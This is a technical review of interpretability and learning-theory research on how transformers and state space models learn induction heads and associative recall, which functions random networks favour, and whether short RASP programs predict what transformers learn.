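*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose the input is d a b c a.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | a | b | c | a |
| Previous token, copied in by the first head | none | d | a | b | c |

The first head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. At position 5, the second head's query represents the token a. Its keys represent the copied tokens in the bottom row, so only position 3 matches. The head attends there and copies b into the prediction. The rule works for any a and b, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

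*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough for an induction head. The first layer only has to use relative position, and the second only has to compare tokens. The second layer also produces the answer. In one experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output, while the second layer still received its usual input, lowered accuracy by 0.01%, to 99.98%.

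If the token `a` has already occurred several times, the usual formal version of the task is to output the token that came after its most recent earlier occurrence. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example `baebcabebdea`. The first `a` is followed by `e` and the second by `b`, so the answer for the final `a` is `b`.

An attention network can form an induction circuit by changing very few of its weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified two-layer network with 28D² weights, where D is the length of each token's content vector. It proves that if the weights start at zero and rotating the data doesn't change its distribution, training can move the weights along only 19 directions. In experiments, three of these directions came to dominate, and together they form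 an induction circuit. The ideal circuit has only 3D nonzero weights, or 96 of 28,672 when D = 32. The circuit formed slightly sooner when training was restricted to those three directions.

But the number of weights doesn't predict how long training takes. Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in the three-direction version, the time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the context length, even though the circuit needs the same 3D weights at every length.

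### What one layer lacks

In a single standard layer, the key at position 3 depends only on the token `b` and its position. The key doesn't encode that `a` came before, so a query for `a` can't match it. The query can match the earlier `a` at position 2, but copying from there yields `a`.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem about size. For a one-layer transformer that solves the task on inputs of length n,

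number of heads × width × bits of precision ≥ constant × n

Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits. Now suppose her bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. They build the sequence

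0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

in which Alice's bits are in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so an induction head would output the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore send Bob one average value and one total weight per head, and Bob can add his own tokens to the average. The message takes roughly heads × width × precision bits. If the transformer solved the task, Bob could use this message to recover any of the k bits, so the message can't be much shorter than k bits. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments show that small one-layer transformers can't recognize correctly nested brackets.

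The theorem leaves open whether a very wide one-layer network could learn the task. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) tried widths of up to 2,048 on a closely related recall task, and width made no difference. The test loss changed suddenly during training, much as it does when induction heads form in deeper networks, but accuracy stayed low. A sudden change in loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the circuit.

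### Supplying the previous token

Olsson and colleagues tested the circuit by changing how attention computes its keys. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head has one extra trainable number, which sets a proportion s between 0 and 1:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

If s is close to 0, the key at position 3 in the example is the key of a, while the value still comes from b. A single head can then match a and copy b.

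"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares ordinary language models with models that have smeared keys, meaning that each token's attention key is mixed with the previous token's. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models never made this jump. One-layer models with smeared keys did, and models with two or more layers made it earlier with smeared keys than without them.

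The one-layer result shows that training finds induction once the architecture can express it at a reasonable size. The earlier timing in deeper models is better evidence for closeness, because those models could already express induction and the change removed the need to learn a separate previous-token head. But the change may also have lowered the best achievable loss, so the result doesn't completely isolate closeness. Olsson and colleagues caution that large models may use further mechanisms, so this experiment doesn't show how much of a language model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

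Okpekpe and Orvieto obtained a similar result with a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few of its predecessors using fixed weights. A one-layer attention model scored 2% on their recall task without convolutions and 99% with them before the queries, keys and values. A convolution on the keys alone produced the same gain.

### Joining inputs to answers

A network that implements gradient descent can also use the first half of the induction circuit when inputs and answers arrive as separate tokens and the first layer has to join them. To see when a two-layer network learns to do this, von Oswald and colleagues measured how strongly each of the first layer's outputs depended on each input token. Shortly before the loss fell to the level of one gradient step, the outputs became sensitive to the neighbouring token but stayed insensitive to the others. Training took about ten times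 as long as when inputs and answers came already paired, and its speed varied greatly between random starts.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that either a linear or a softmax head can join the tokens, but they could train the network only after replacing the linear first layer with a softmax one. A plausible reason is that softmax can concentrate almost all attention on one position, whereas a linear head can do this only if the scores for every other position are close to zero. That explanation would fit the closeness hypothesis, but the researchers call these findings preliminary.

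The second halves of the two mechanisms are also similar. Suppose each token in d a b c a is an answer whose input is the token before it, and different tokens are represented by perpendicular unit vectors. One gradient step, starting from zero, weights each answer by how well its input matches the query, the final a, so it predicts a multiple of the sum of all tokens that followed an earlier a. Here the sum is b, which is also the induction head's answer. For b a e b c a b e b d e a, the gradient step gives e and b equal weight, while the rule that uses the most recent earlier a gives b. To tell the two algorithms apart, a researcher therefore needs sequences in which a token has had more than one successor.

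### Where seven architectures store the association

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with six alternatives on associative recall. In this task, the input lists pairs and then repeats the first member of one pair, and the model must give the second. For example, after A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the correct answer is 3. The letters (keys) and digits (values) are tokens, not the key and value vectors inside an attention head.

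Each sequence had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Each experiment involved about 200 small models with different architectures, widths and learning rates. Several of the architectures are state space models, which compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory. The best known is Mamba, which also applies a short convolution in every layer. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolution layers with linear attention layers.

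To locate the association, the researchers replaced the relevant key in the context, which usually made the network fail. They then restored the original activations at one position, just before the second layer. If restoring the value's position recovers the correct answer, the first layer must have stored the key there for the second layer to use, as in the induction circuit. If restoring the final query's position is enough to recover it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models of width 256.

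| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

H3 and BaseConv, the other two architectures, barely learned the task. Attention and Based both store the key at the value's position, but Based does this with a convolution rather than an attention head. Without position embeddings, attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%.

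Mamba seemed to work differently, since its first layer retrieved the answer on its own. A one-layer Mamba reached 96% accuracy, compared with 91% for a two-layer one, while one-layer attention and one-layer Based failed. Arora and colleagues suspected that the convolution inside that layer was forming the association, so they varied its kernel size, the number of tokens it covers, which is normally four in Mamba. Mamba failed with no convolution or with a kernel of one, which covers only the current token, and accuracy jumped when the kernel reached two.

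They then restored the convolution's output at individual positions. In nine of the ten trained Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the position of the *next* key. In A 2 C 3, for example, information about A reaches C, where the convolution also takes 2 as input. The state space component then retrieves the answer from there.

### A task with variable distances

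In ordinary recall, a value always comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates tree-structured sequences, and the network has to find a given token's parent. The distance between the two varies.

Most architectures used the same mechanism as before. But Mamba without its convolutions still reached 93.4%, slightly more than Based with its convolutions. Restoring the value's position now recovered most of the performance, so this version of Mamba had learned two-layer induction.

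Mamba can learn two-layer induction using its state space layers, but when it had convolutions, it learned the one-layer method instead. The closeness hypothesis predicts this if closeness is measured by the number of layers. But Mamba also performed better with convolutions, so it may have learned the one-layer method because that method worked better.

The tree task is a less pure test of recall than the ordinary recall task because some parent-child pairs are more common than others, and a network can memorize them. When Arora and colleagues held some pairs out of training, attention's accuracy at width 256 was 95.6% on pairs seen in training and 68.1% on the held-out pairs.

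### Failures that may come from tuning

The evidence conflicts on whether Mamba needs its convolution for ordinary recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer models on a version of the task with several queries per sequence, and Mamba reached 99% accuracy with the convolution and 98% without it. They also found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates, which a coarse search can miss, while two-layer attention succeeds over a wide range.

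Arora and colleagues also searched over learning rates, and several queries per sequence give the network more feedback, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Their interventions still show that Mamba uses its convolution when it has one, but neither those interventions nor a failed training run can show whether Mamba needs the convolution.

The same caution applies to the benchmark in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026). Each context is a sequence of random vectors. The query resembles exactly one of them, at a random position, and the network has to output a fixed transformation of the vector after the match. The data contains no recurring pairs to memorize and no fixed distance between query and match. With less varied data, the same transformer may learn a shortcut instead of induction.

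Transformers with 2 to 32 layers learned the task, and both heads of the circuit appeared just as the loss dropped. One-layer transformers never solved it. Four architectures without attention, with comparable numbers of weights, also did worse than the deeper transformers. The lowest possible loss was 0.01 because of noise in the data. S4, a state space model, took over 12,000 steps to reach a loss of 0.05, while a transformer with the Llama 3 design took fewer than 400. H3 and Hyena stayed above 0.1, and the GRU did even worse.

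Gonon and colleagues used one learning rate for all the architectures in this comparison. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that some models, including Hyena, work only within a narrow range of learning rates, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap. Gonon and colleagues did try deeper and wider versions of these networks, without success.

The transformer results don't have this problem and identify the mechanism fairly well. Gonon and colleagues froze a trained transformer's internal layers and retrained only its input and output weights to classify handwritten characters from examples. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. The heads had therefore learned a form of matching and copying that didn't depend on the original random vectors.

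Their theoretical analysis also bears on how to measure closeness. They fixed the previous-token step and studied only the weights that match the query with earlier tokens. In a noise-free version of the task, no finite weights fit typical data perfectly, because softmax always leaves a little attention on the wrong positions. They proved that if training drives the loss to zero and several technical conditions hold, the weights grow without bound while their direction converges to that of the smallest weights that score the correct match at least 1 above every alternative. The final mechanism is therefore infinitely far from zero, but the size of the weights still determines which solution training approaches.

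### Starting closer to the mechanism

All these comparisons change what the network can compute, how well it can do the task, or both. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by changing only Mamba's starting weights.

In a state space layer, the effect of token j on the output at position i has roughly the form

Cᵢ · (decay between j and i) · Bⱼ

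where C and B are vectors computed from the tokens. If the decay factor is 0.9 per token, only about 0.5% of a token's influence survives 50 steps. If the factor is 1, nothing decays, and the layer becomes a form of linear attention with C as the query and B as the key. Trockman and colleagues started the decay factor near 1 and made the weights for C and B similar, so that related tokens would match. All the weights remained trainable.

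A four-layer Mamba then learned to copy strings in a few hundred steps, whereas earlier work had reported tens of thousands. It also copied strings twice as long as those in training with reasonable accuracy. Mamba 2 with a memory of size 32 and the new initialization performed about as well on longer strings as it did with a memory of size 512 and the standard initialization, and recall improved too.

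The architecture and the best achievable loss were the same for both starts, so neither can explain the improvement. The improvement is good evidence that the distance between the starting weights and a useful mechanism affects whether training finds that mechanism within a given number of steps. However, slower decay also lets the training signal reach distant tokens, and the new start may have helped for that reason rather than because it was near the final weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay makes Mamba hard to train, since DeltaNet, whose memory need not decay in the same way, trained about as reliably as a transformer.

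A model also seems able to learn the mechanism when its starting weights are far from it. Trockman and colleagues found layers with slow decay and matching C and B weights in a Mamba model that had started with ordinary weights and trained on a large amount of text. When they used the weights from one of these layers as the starting point for every layer of a new network, it learned to copy much more easily.

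The algorithm the layer ends up with is less certain. After training on copying, the specially initialized layer had an attention pattern much like that of a real attention layer in the same position, but the resemblance was less clear for associative recall. Mamba also copied better than linear attention of the same size, so it had learned something beyond the linear attention it was initialized to resemble.

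### The same algorithm in different components

Whether attention, Based and Mamba run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the definition of the algorithm is. Arora and colleagues first classified Mamba's method as direct retrieval rather than induction. After finding the key-value association in the convolution, they reclassified the method as induction, under a definition that requires only two stages, one that associates key with value and one that retrieves the answer. If the definition also specifies where the network stores the association, Mamba differs from the other two.

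All three use these two stages, but this is weak evidence for the closeness hypothesis because the task more or less requires them. A value token contains no information about its key, so a successful network has to combine key and value somewhere and then find the combination that matches the query.

The task doesn't determine which component forms the association, and the architecture was more informative here. A smeared key or a short convolution gives direct access to the previous token, and networks that had one generally used it instead of learning a separate previous-token head. Arora and colleagues guessed the convolution's role in Mamba before they tested it. They also expected to find the key stored at the value's position, as in attention and Based, but in nine of the ten models it was stored at the next key's position.

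## Which functions do networks favour before any training?

A network with random weights already computes some function, though usually a useless one. Researchers can draw weights at random before training to estimate what share of possible weight settings produces each function. They could then use these shares to predict what the network will learn.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave the name "parameter-function map" to the rule that assigns a function to every setting of the weights. They studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

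If every function had an equal share, the same one would almost never come up twice, even in the 10 billion draws that Valle Pérez and colleagues made. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the results closely fitted

probability of the function ranked r = 1 / (128 × ln 2 × r)

The most common function therefore takes up about 1.1% of weight space. The formula implies that the shares range over 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because only the most common functions turn up in 10 billion draws. If the formula holds for every function, half of weight space is covered by about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions, which is one in every 2 × 10¹⁹ of those available.

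The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv method, which counts roughly how many distinct patterns are needed to build the list of 128 answers. A list of zeros therefore scores much lower than a list of coin flips. Every function with a high probability had a low score. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and drawing the weights from a different distribution changed little.

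### Why complex functions are rare

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on a function's probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

K(f) is the function's estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, ten more units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000.

The bound rests on the idea that a common function has a short description, so it can't be very complex. If a function has probability p, at most 1/p functions can be at least as common, so its rank in a list ordered from most to least common is at most 1/p. Anyone who knows the network's design can recover the function from its rank, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits to write down. The argument doesn't prove that some functions are more common than others, and it allows for simple functions that are rare.

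The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that in an ordinary network this growth nearly cancels the drop in each function's probability. Functions with a complexity of 30 are about 1,000 times as numerous as those with a complexity of 20, but each is about 1,000 times less likely to be drawn, so a random draw is about equally likely to produce either level of complexity. If each were only 32 times less likely, a draw would produce the higher complexity about 32 times as often as the lower one.

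Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions in a ten-layer tanh network by raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as common as the average function, but complex functions were now more common in total. The researchers then trained networks with each size of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors. The networks with smaller starting weights made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

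This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and the trained networks changed with it. But larger starting weights also change where training begins, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the starting point.

### How the architecture changes the favoured functions

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues gave networks of many designs random weights and computed each network's output on a grid of inputs. For a network with two inputs, the outputs form a grey-scale picture of the function. The team measured each function's complexity by how much fine, rapidly varying detail it contained, and checked this measure against two others.

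| Design | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU, at any depth or weight size | Low |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| More neurons per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalization | Hardly depends on weight size |
| Residual connections | Low at any depth |
| Gates that multiply signals together | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

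The contrast between ReLU and tanh comes from how each neuron responds when its input is scaled up. Doubling the input to a ReLU neuron doubles its output without changing the shape of the response, whereas doubling the input to a tanh neuron makes the response steeper and more like a sudden step. Several layers of steep steps produce a very irregular function.

Only some network designs are biased towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias towards low or high frequencies by making its weights the coefficients of sine waves. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training.

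The complexity of the functions an architecture computes with random weights correlated strongly with the complexity of the functions it learned. This supports the closeness hypothesis in a broad sense, since a measurement made before training predicted something about the result. However, gradient descent can also find complex functions that random draws almost never produce, because those functions need precisely adjusted weights.

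### Sensitivity and the case of parity

For sequence models, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured complexity by sensitivity:

sensitivity = probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output

A function that copies the first of 20 bits has a sensitivity of 0.05. Parity has a sensitivity of 1, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Most functions have a sensitivity close to 0.5.

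Random transformers had much lower sensitivity than random LSTMs when both had large weights, drawn either uniformly between −10 and 10 or from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. The size of the difference therefore depends on how the weights are drawn.

The researchers also trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so no function that fits them is better than another on new strings. Both architectures fitted the labels almost perfectly, but the transformers learned functions with much lower sensitivity. Training error can't explain this difference, so the result is good evidence that architecture affects which of many equally good functions a network learns. It doesn't establish that the cause is the share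 of weight space each function occupies, because the two architectures also train differently.

A bias toward low-sensitivity functions helps when the target function also has low sensitivity. On rules that depend on only a few of the input bits, transformers generalized almost perfectly even with 10% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly. But *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the same bias makes transformers less able to recover the true function when the errors are in the input bits instead of the labels.

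Parity is at the other extreme. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, such as parity, on long inputs, a tiny change to its weights tends to make it compute a very different function with much lower sensitivity. The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, so random draws will almost never hit them and training has little to guide it towards them.

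This explains more than theories of what transformers can express do, since transformers can express parity. It also fits the fact that recurrent networks, whose sensitivity is higher, don't have the same difficulty with parity. But the theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't fully explain why Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed on strings of only eight bits.

### Does training follow the shares?

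A rare solution can be easy to find. Suppose a network has a single weight between −10 and 10, and only values within 0.001 of 3 solve the task. A random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it, but gradient descent on the loss (w − 3)² succeeds from any starting weight. Gradient descent follows a path, so its chance of finding a function depends on the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to that function.

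One can reply that the shares only need to predict which function training finds among those that fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that make no training errors. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

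They trained a network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets of answers as a different function. For comparison, they estimated how often each function would occur among random weights that fitted the training data.

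Under both methods, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results. The probabilities of the common functions typically agreed within a factor of ten, and the average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random ones. Other optimizers, convolutional networks and an LSTM showed similar agreement.

This is strong evidence that training and random sampling produce similar behaviour, but the agreement is less surprising than it seems given 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error rates of individual images. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore also give similar probabilities for whole functions. The random-sampling estimates also rely on a Gaussian process approximation, which is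 exact only for infinitely wide networks.

The 2025 study went further and predicted the complexity of what SGD would learn in the seven-bit network. The forecast for complexity K is proportional to

P(K) × (1 − error at K)ᵐ

P(K) is the total share of functions with complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and the error comes from the functions of complexity K that are closest to the target. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The forecast matched the main trends across 1,000 training runs for several targets and training set sizes. However, it requires knowing the target function in advance, and it predicts only the complexity of the learned function, which many other functions may share.

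In other experiments, the training path matters more. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes, using SGD with a low learning rate. Every version reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 made almost no difference.

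These networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, so multiplying the weights in front of it by a constant barely changes the function. Each function's share should therefore have been about the same at every starting weight size, and most of the difference in test accuracy probably came from the path training took. The optimizer Adam reduced the gap to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it. But a training method whose result doesn't depend on its starting point doesn't necessarily sample functions in proportion to their shares, since it may have other biases.

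In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient training with random sampling more directly. They used networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, so a function's share can be found by counting the weight settings that produce it. Drawing random weights until some fit the data would take far too long, so they used a random walk through weight space that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many settings have each combination.

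For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were as follows.

| Training images | Test accuracy, typical random network that fits the data | Test accuracy, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues found a similar trend for most of their networks and a second dataset, and concluded that optimization matters most when data is scarce and architecture matters more as data grows. The comparison helps reconcile earlier studies, which had found opposite results with small and large training sets. But a shrinking gap is weak evidence that training follows the shares. More data rules out more of the poor functions, so any two methods that fit the data tend to become more alike. With 600 images, gradient training still led by 5 to 14 points.

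The answer may also depend on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a network learns to fill in a matrix by writing it as a product of several others. It proves that most weight settings that fit the data generalize well if the network is deep relative to its width, but not if it is wide. In the wide case, gradient descent is necessary for good generalization. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves that some random networks that fit the data generalize. It also notes an experiment in which extra width helped SGD but not random sampling.

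### The volume around a trained network

Random draws will never produce a language model in practice, so its share of weight space has to be estimated another way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and move away in random directions until the network's predictions change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same.

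For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing a network in this region at random is one in 10^360,000,000, a factor of about 10¹² per weight. Training still found this function, so a function's small share doesn't by itself mean that training won't find it.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalized worse, and its region was smaller by the end of training. Regions also tended to shrink as networks learned more. One would expect both results if functions that generalize well occupy larger regions.

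The absolute estimates are much less certain. A region can extend very far in a few directions that random probes almost always miss, so the simplest version of the method underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by probing flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true value. They also think training probably doesn't sample weight settings strictly in proportion to their volume and loss. They find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends up in one low-loss region rather than another.

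### Random layers with trained embeddings

Another way to look for algorithms in an untrained network is to freeze most of it. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final list into a prediction.

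The table gives their test accuracies for two-layer networks, in percent. Width is the length of each token's list of numbers. The recall task is associative recall with markers as keys.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Recall | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
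| Balanced brackets | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

On the recall task, the attention patterns resembled an induction circuit. Each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the matching value in the second. Training never adjusted the query and key weights that produced these patterns.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithms are present in transformers before training. This is true in the sense that the frozen layers carry out the algorithm if the inputs are encoded in the right way. But finding that encoding takes a large search, since for addition modulo 199 the embeddings and unembedding contain more than 400,000 trainable parameters. The bracket task is more convincing because it has only four tokens. The network reached 100% accuracy on it by adjusting about 8,000 parameters, even with the position embeddings frozen.

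The code works by confining the network's activity to a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful. Wider networks offer more directions to choose from, which explains why width mattered so much. Teney and colleagues, however, found that width had no effect on the complexity of a random network's function. So an algorithm may take up no larger a share of weight space in a wide network than in a narrow one, but training can reach it in the wide network by changing far fewer layers.

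The method fails when a task needs many directions at once. Networks with random layers memorized under 5% of the arbitrary facts in one test, while fully trained networks of the same size memorized 80%. A random transformer of width 512 modelled simple stories only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. Random transformers also became much worse at imitating another small transformer as that transformer's width rose from 12 to 32.

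Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training develops the algorithms they found or builds different ones. Success with frozen layers can't settle this, because a network that can adjust all its weights doesn't have to work around random layers.

### One function, several mechanisms

Researchers usually measure the share of weight space that produces each function, which doesn't show how that share divides among the algorithms that compute the function. Mingard and colleagues group networks even more broadly, treating those that agree on 100 test images as the same function, although they may disagree on other images.

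Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular addition use at least two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, which both arrange the numbers in circles. Zhong and Andreas also found circles in their random transformers, which had perfect test accuracy. Accuracy alone could not show which algorithm these networks used, but two further measurements suggested the Clock.

Scherlis and Belrose's method could in principle help, because it measures the volume of the region around one particular setting of the weights. Researchers could construct a Clock and a Pizza by hand in the same architecture, compare the two volumes before any training, and predict that the mechanism with the larger volume will be more common. But many distant settings can implement the same mechanism, so the volume around one construction may be a poor guide to the mechanism's total share of weight space.

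## Does the shortest program an architecture can run predict what it learns?

A program specifies the steps of a computation, unlike a function's share of weight space. If a programming language has the same basic operations as an architecture, the shortest program for a task in that language could predict the mechanism a network learns.

### A language made of transformer operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, called RASP. Every variable in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. A program can change each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does, or combine entries from different positions, as an attention head does. Combining entries takes two instructions: "select" marks the pairs of positions that satisfy a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. This program decides whether ones make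 up more than half of the input:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "1" else 0)
answer = share > 0.5
```

The first line marks every pair, since 1 always equals 1. For the input 1 1 0, the share of 1s is 2/3 and the answer is true. Like a transformer, RASP has no loops that depend on the input.

The number of layers and heads a program needs predicts how large a transformer has to be to learn the task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, and the best run exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. With one layer fewer, accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy at sorting hardly fell, apparently because the smaller network counted how often each letter of its small alphabet occurred and used the counts to produce the sorted order. The learned attention patterns fully matched the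 program's on only one of the eight tasks, so the programs predicted the size of the network much better than its mechanism.

### Short programs and longer inputs

RASP includes operations that transformers can express but have trouble learning. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a restricted version, RASP-L. Its numbers are small integers. Its programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

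Their conjecture is about length generalization, which means solving longer inputs than those in training. A transformer is likely to generalize this way if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on a simple model of learning in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This is the closeness hypothesis with program length as the measure of closeness.

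Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks. They could write short programs for four of them.

| Task | Short program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at twice the training length |
| Finding the most frequent token | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to length 10 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
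| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to length 35 |
| Copying, repeated tokens | No | Failed |
| Addition | No | No better than chance with five extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five extra tokens |

The two copying tasks illustrate the conjecture. An induction head is enough to copy a sequence in which no token repeats. If the sequence contains only two different tokens, matching doesn't work, so the network has to calculate which position comes next, and RASP-L doesn't allow that calculation.

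Failing to write a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and Zhou and colleagues think finding the shortest one is probably intractable. They get better evidence by changing the input format so that a task gains or loses a short program.

In ordinary addition, a network has to match the digits in each place and write the leftmost digit of the answer first, although that digit can depend on every carry to its right. Zhou and colleagues labelled matching digits with letters and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7, with the answer b1 a9. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through the whole number. With the labels but the usual digit order, the shortest known program is much longer, and networks failed on these long carries until the researchers added more of them to the training data.

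For parity, the networks were given the same kind of labels and had to write down the running parity at each 1. Every network trained on inputs up to length 40 then solved inputs of length 50. The network could now use its own output as memory, so each pass had to perform only one step of the loop.

Intermediate answers also give a network more feedback, which might have helped regardless of program length. But Zhou and colleagues built a scratchpad, a space for intermediate results, that lengthened the program needed for the most-frequent-token task. This scratchpad slowed training and lowered accuracy on longer inputs, even though it gave the network more feedback. Program length is therefore a more convincing explanation than feedback.

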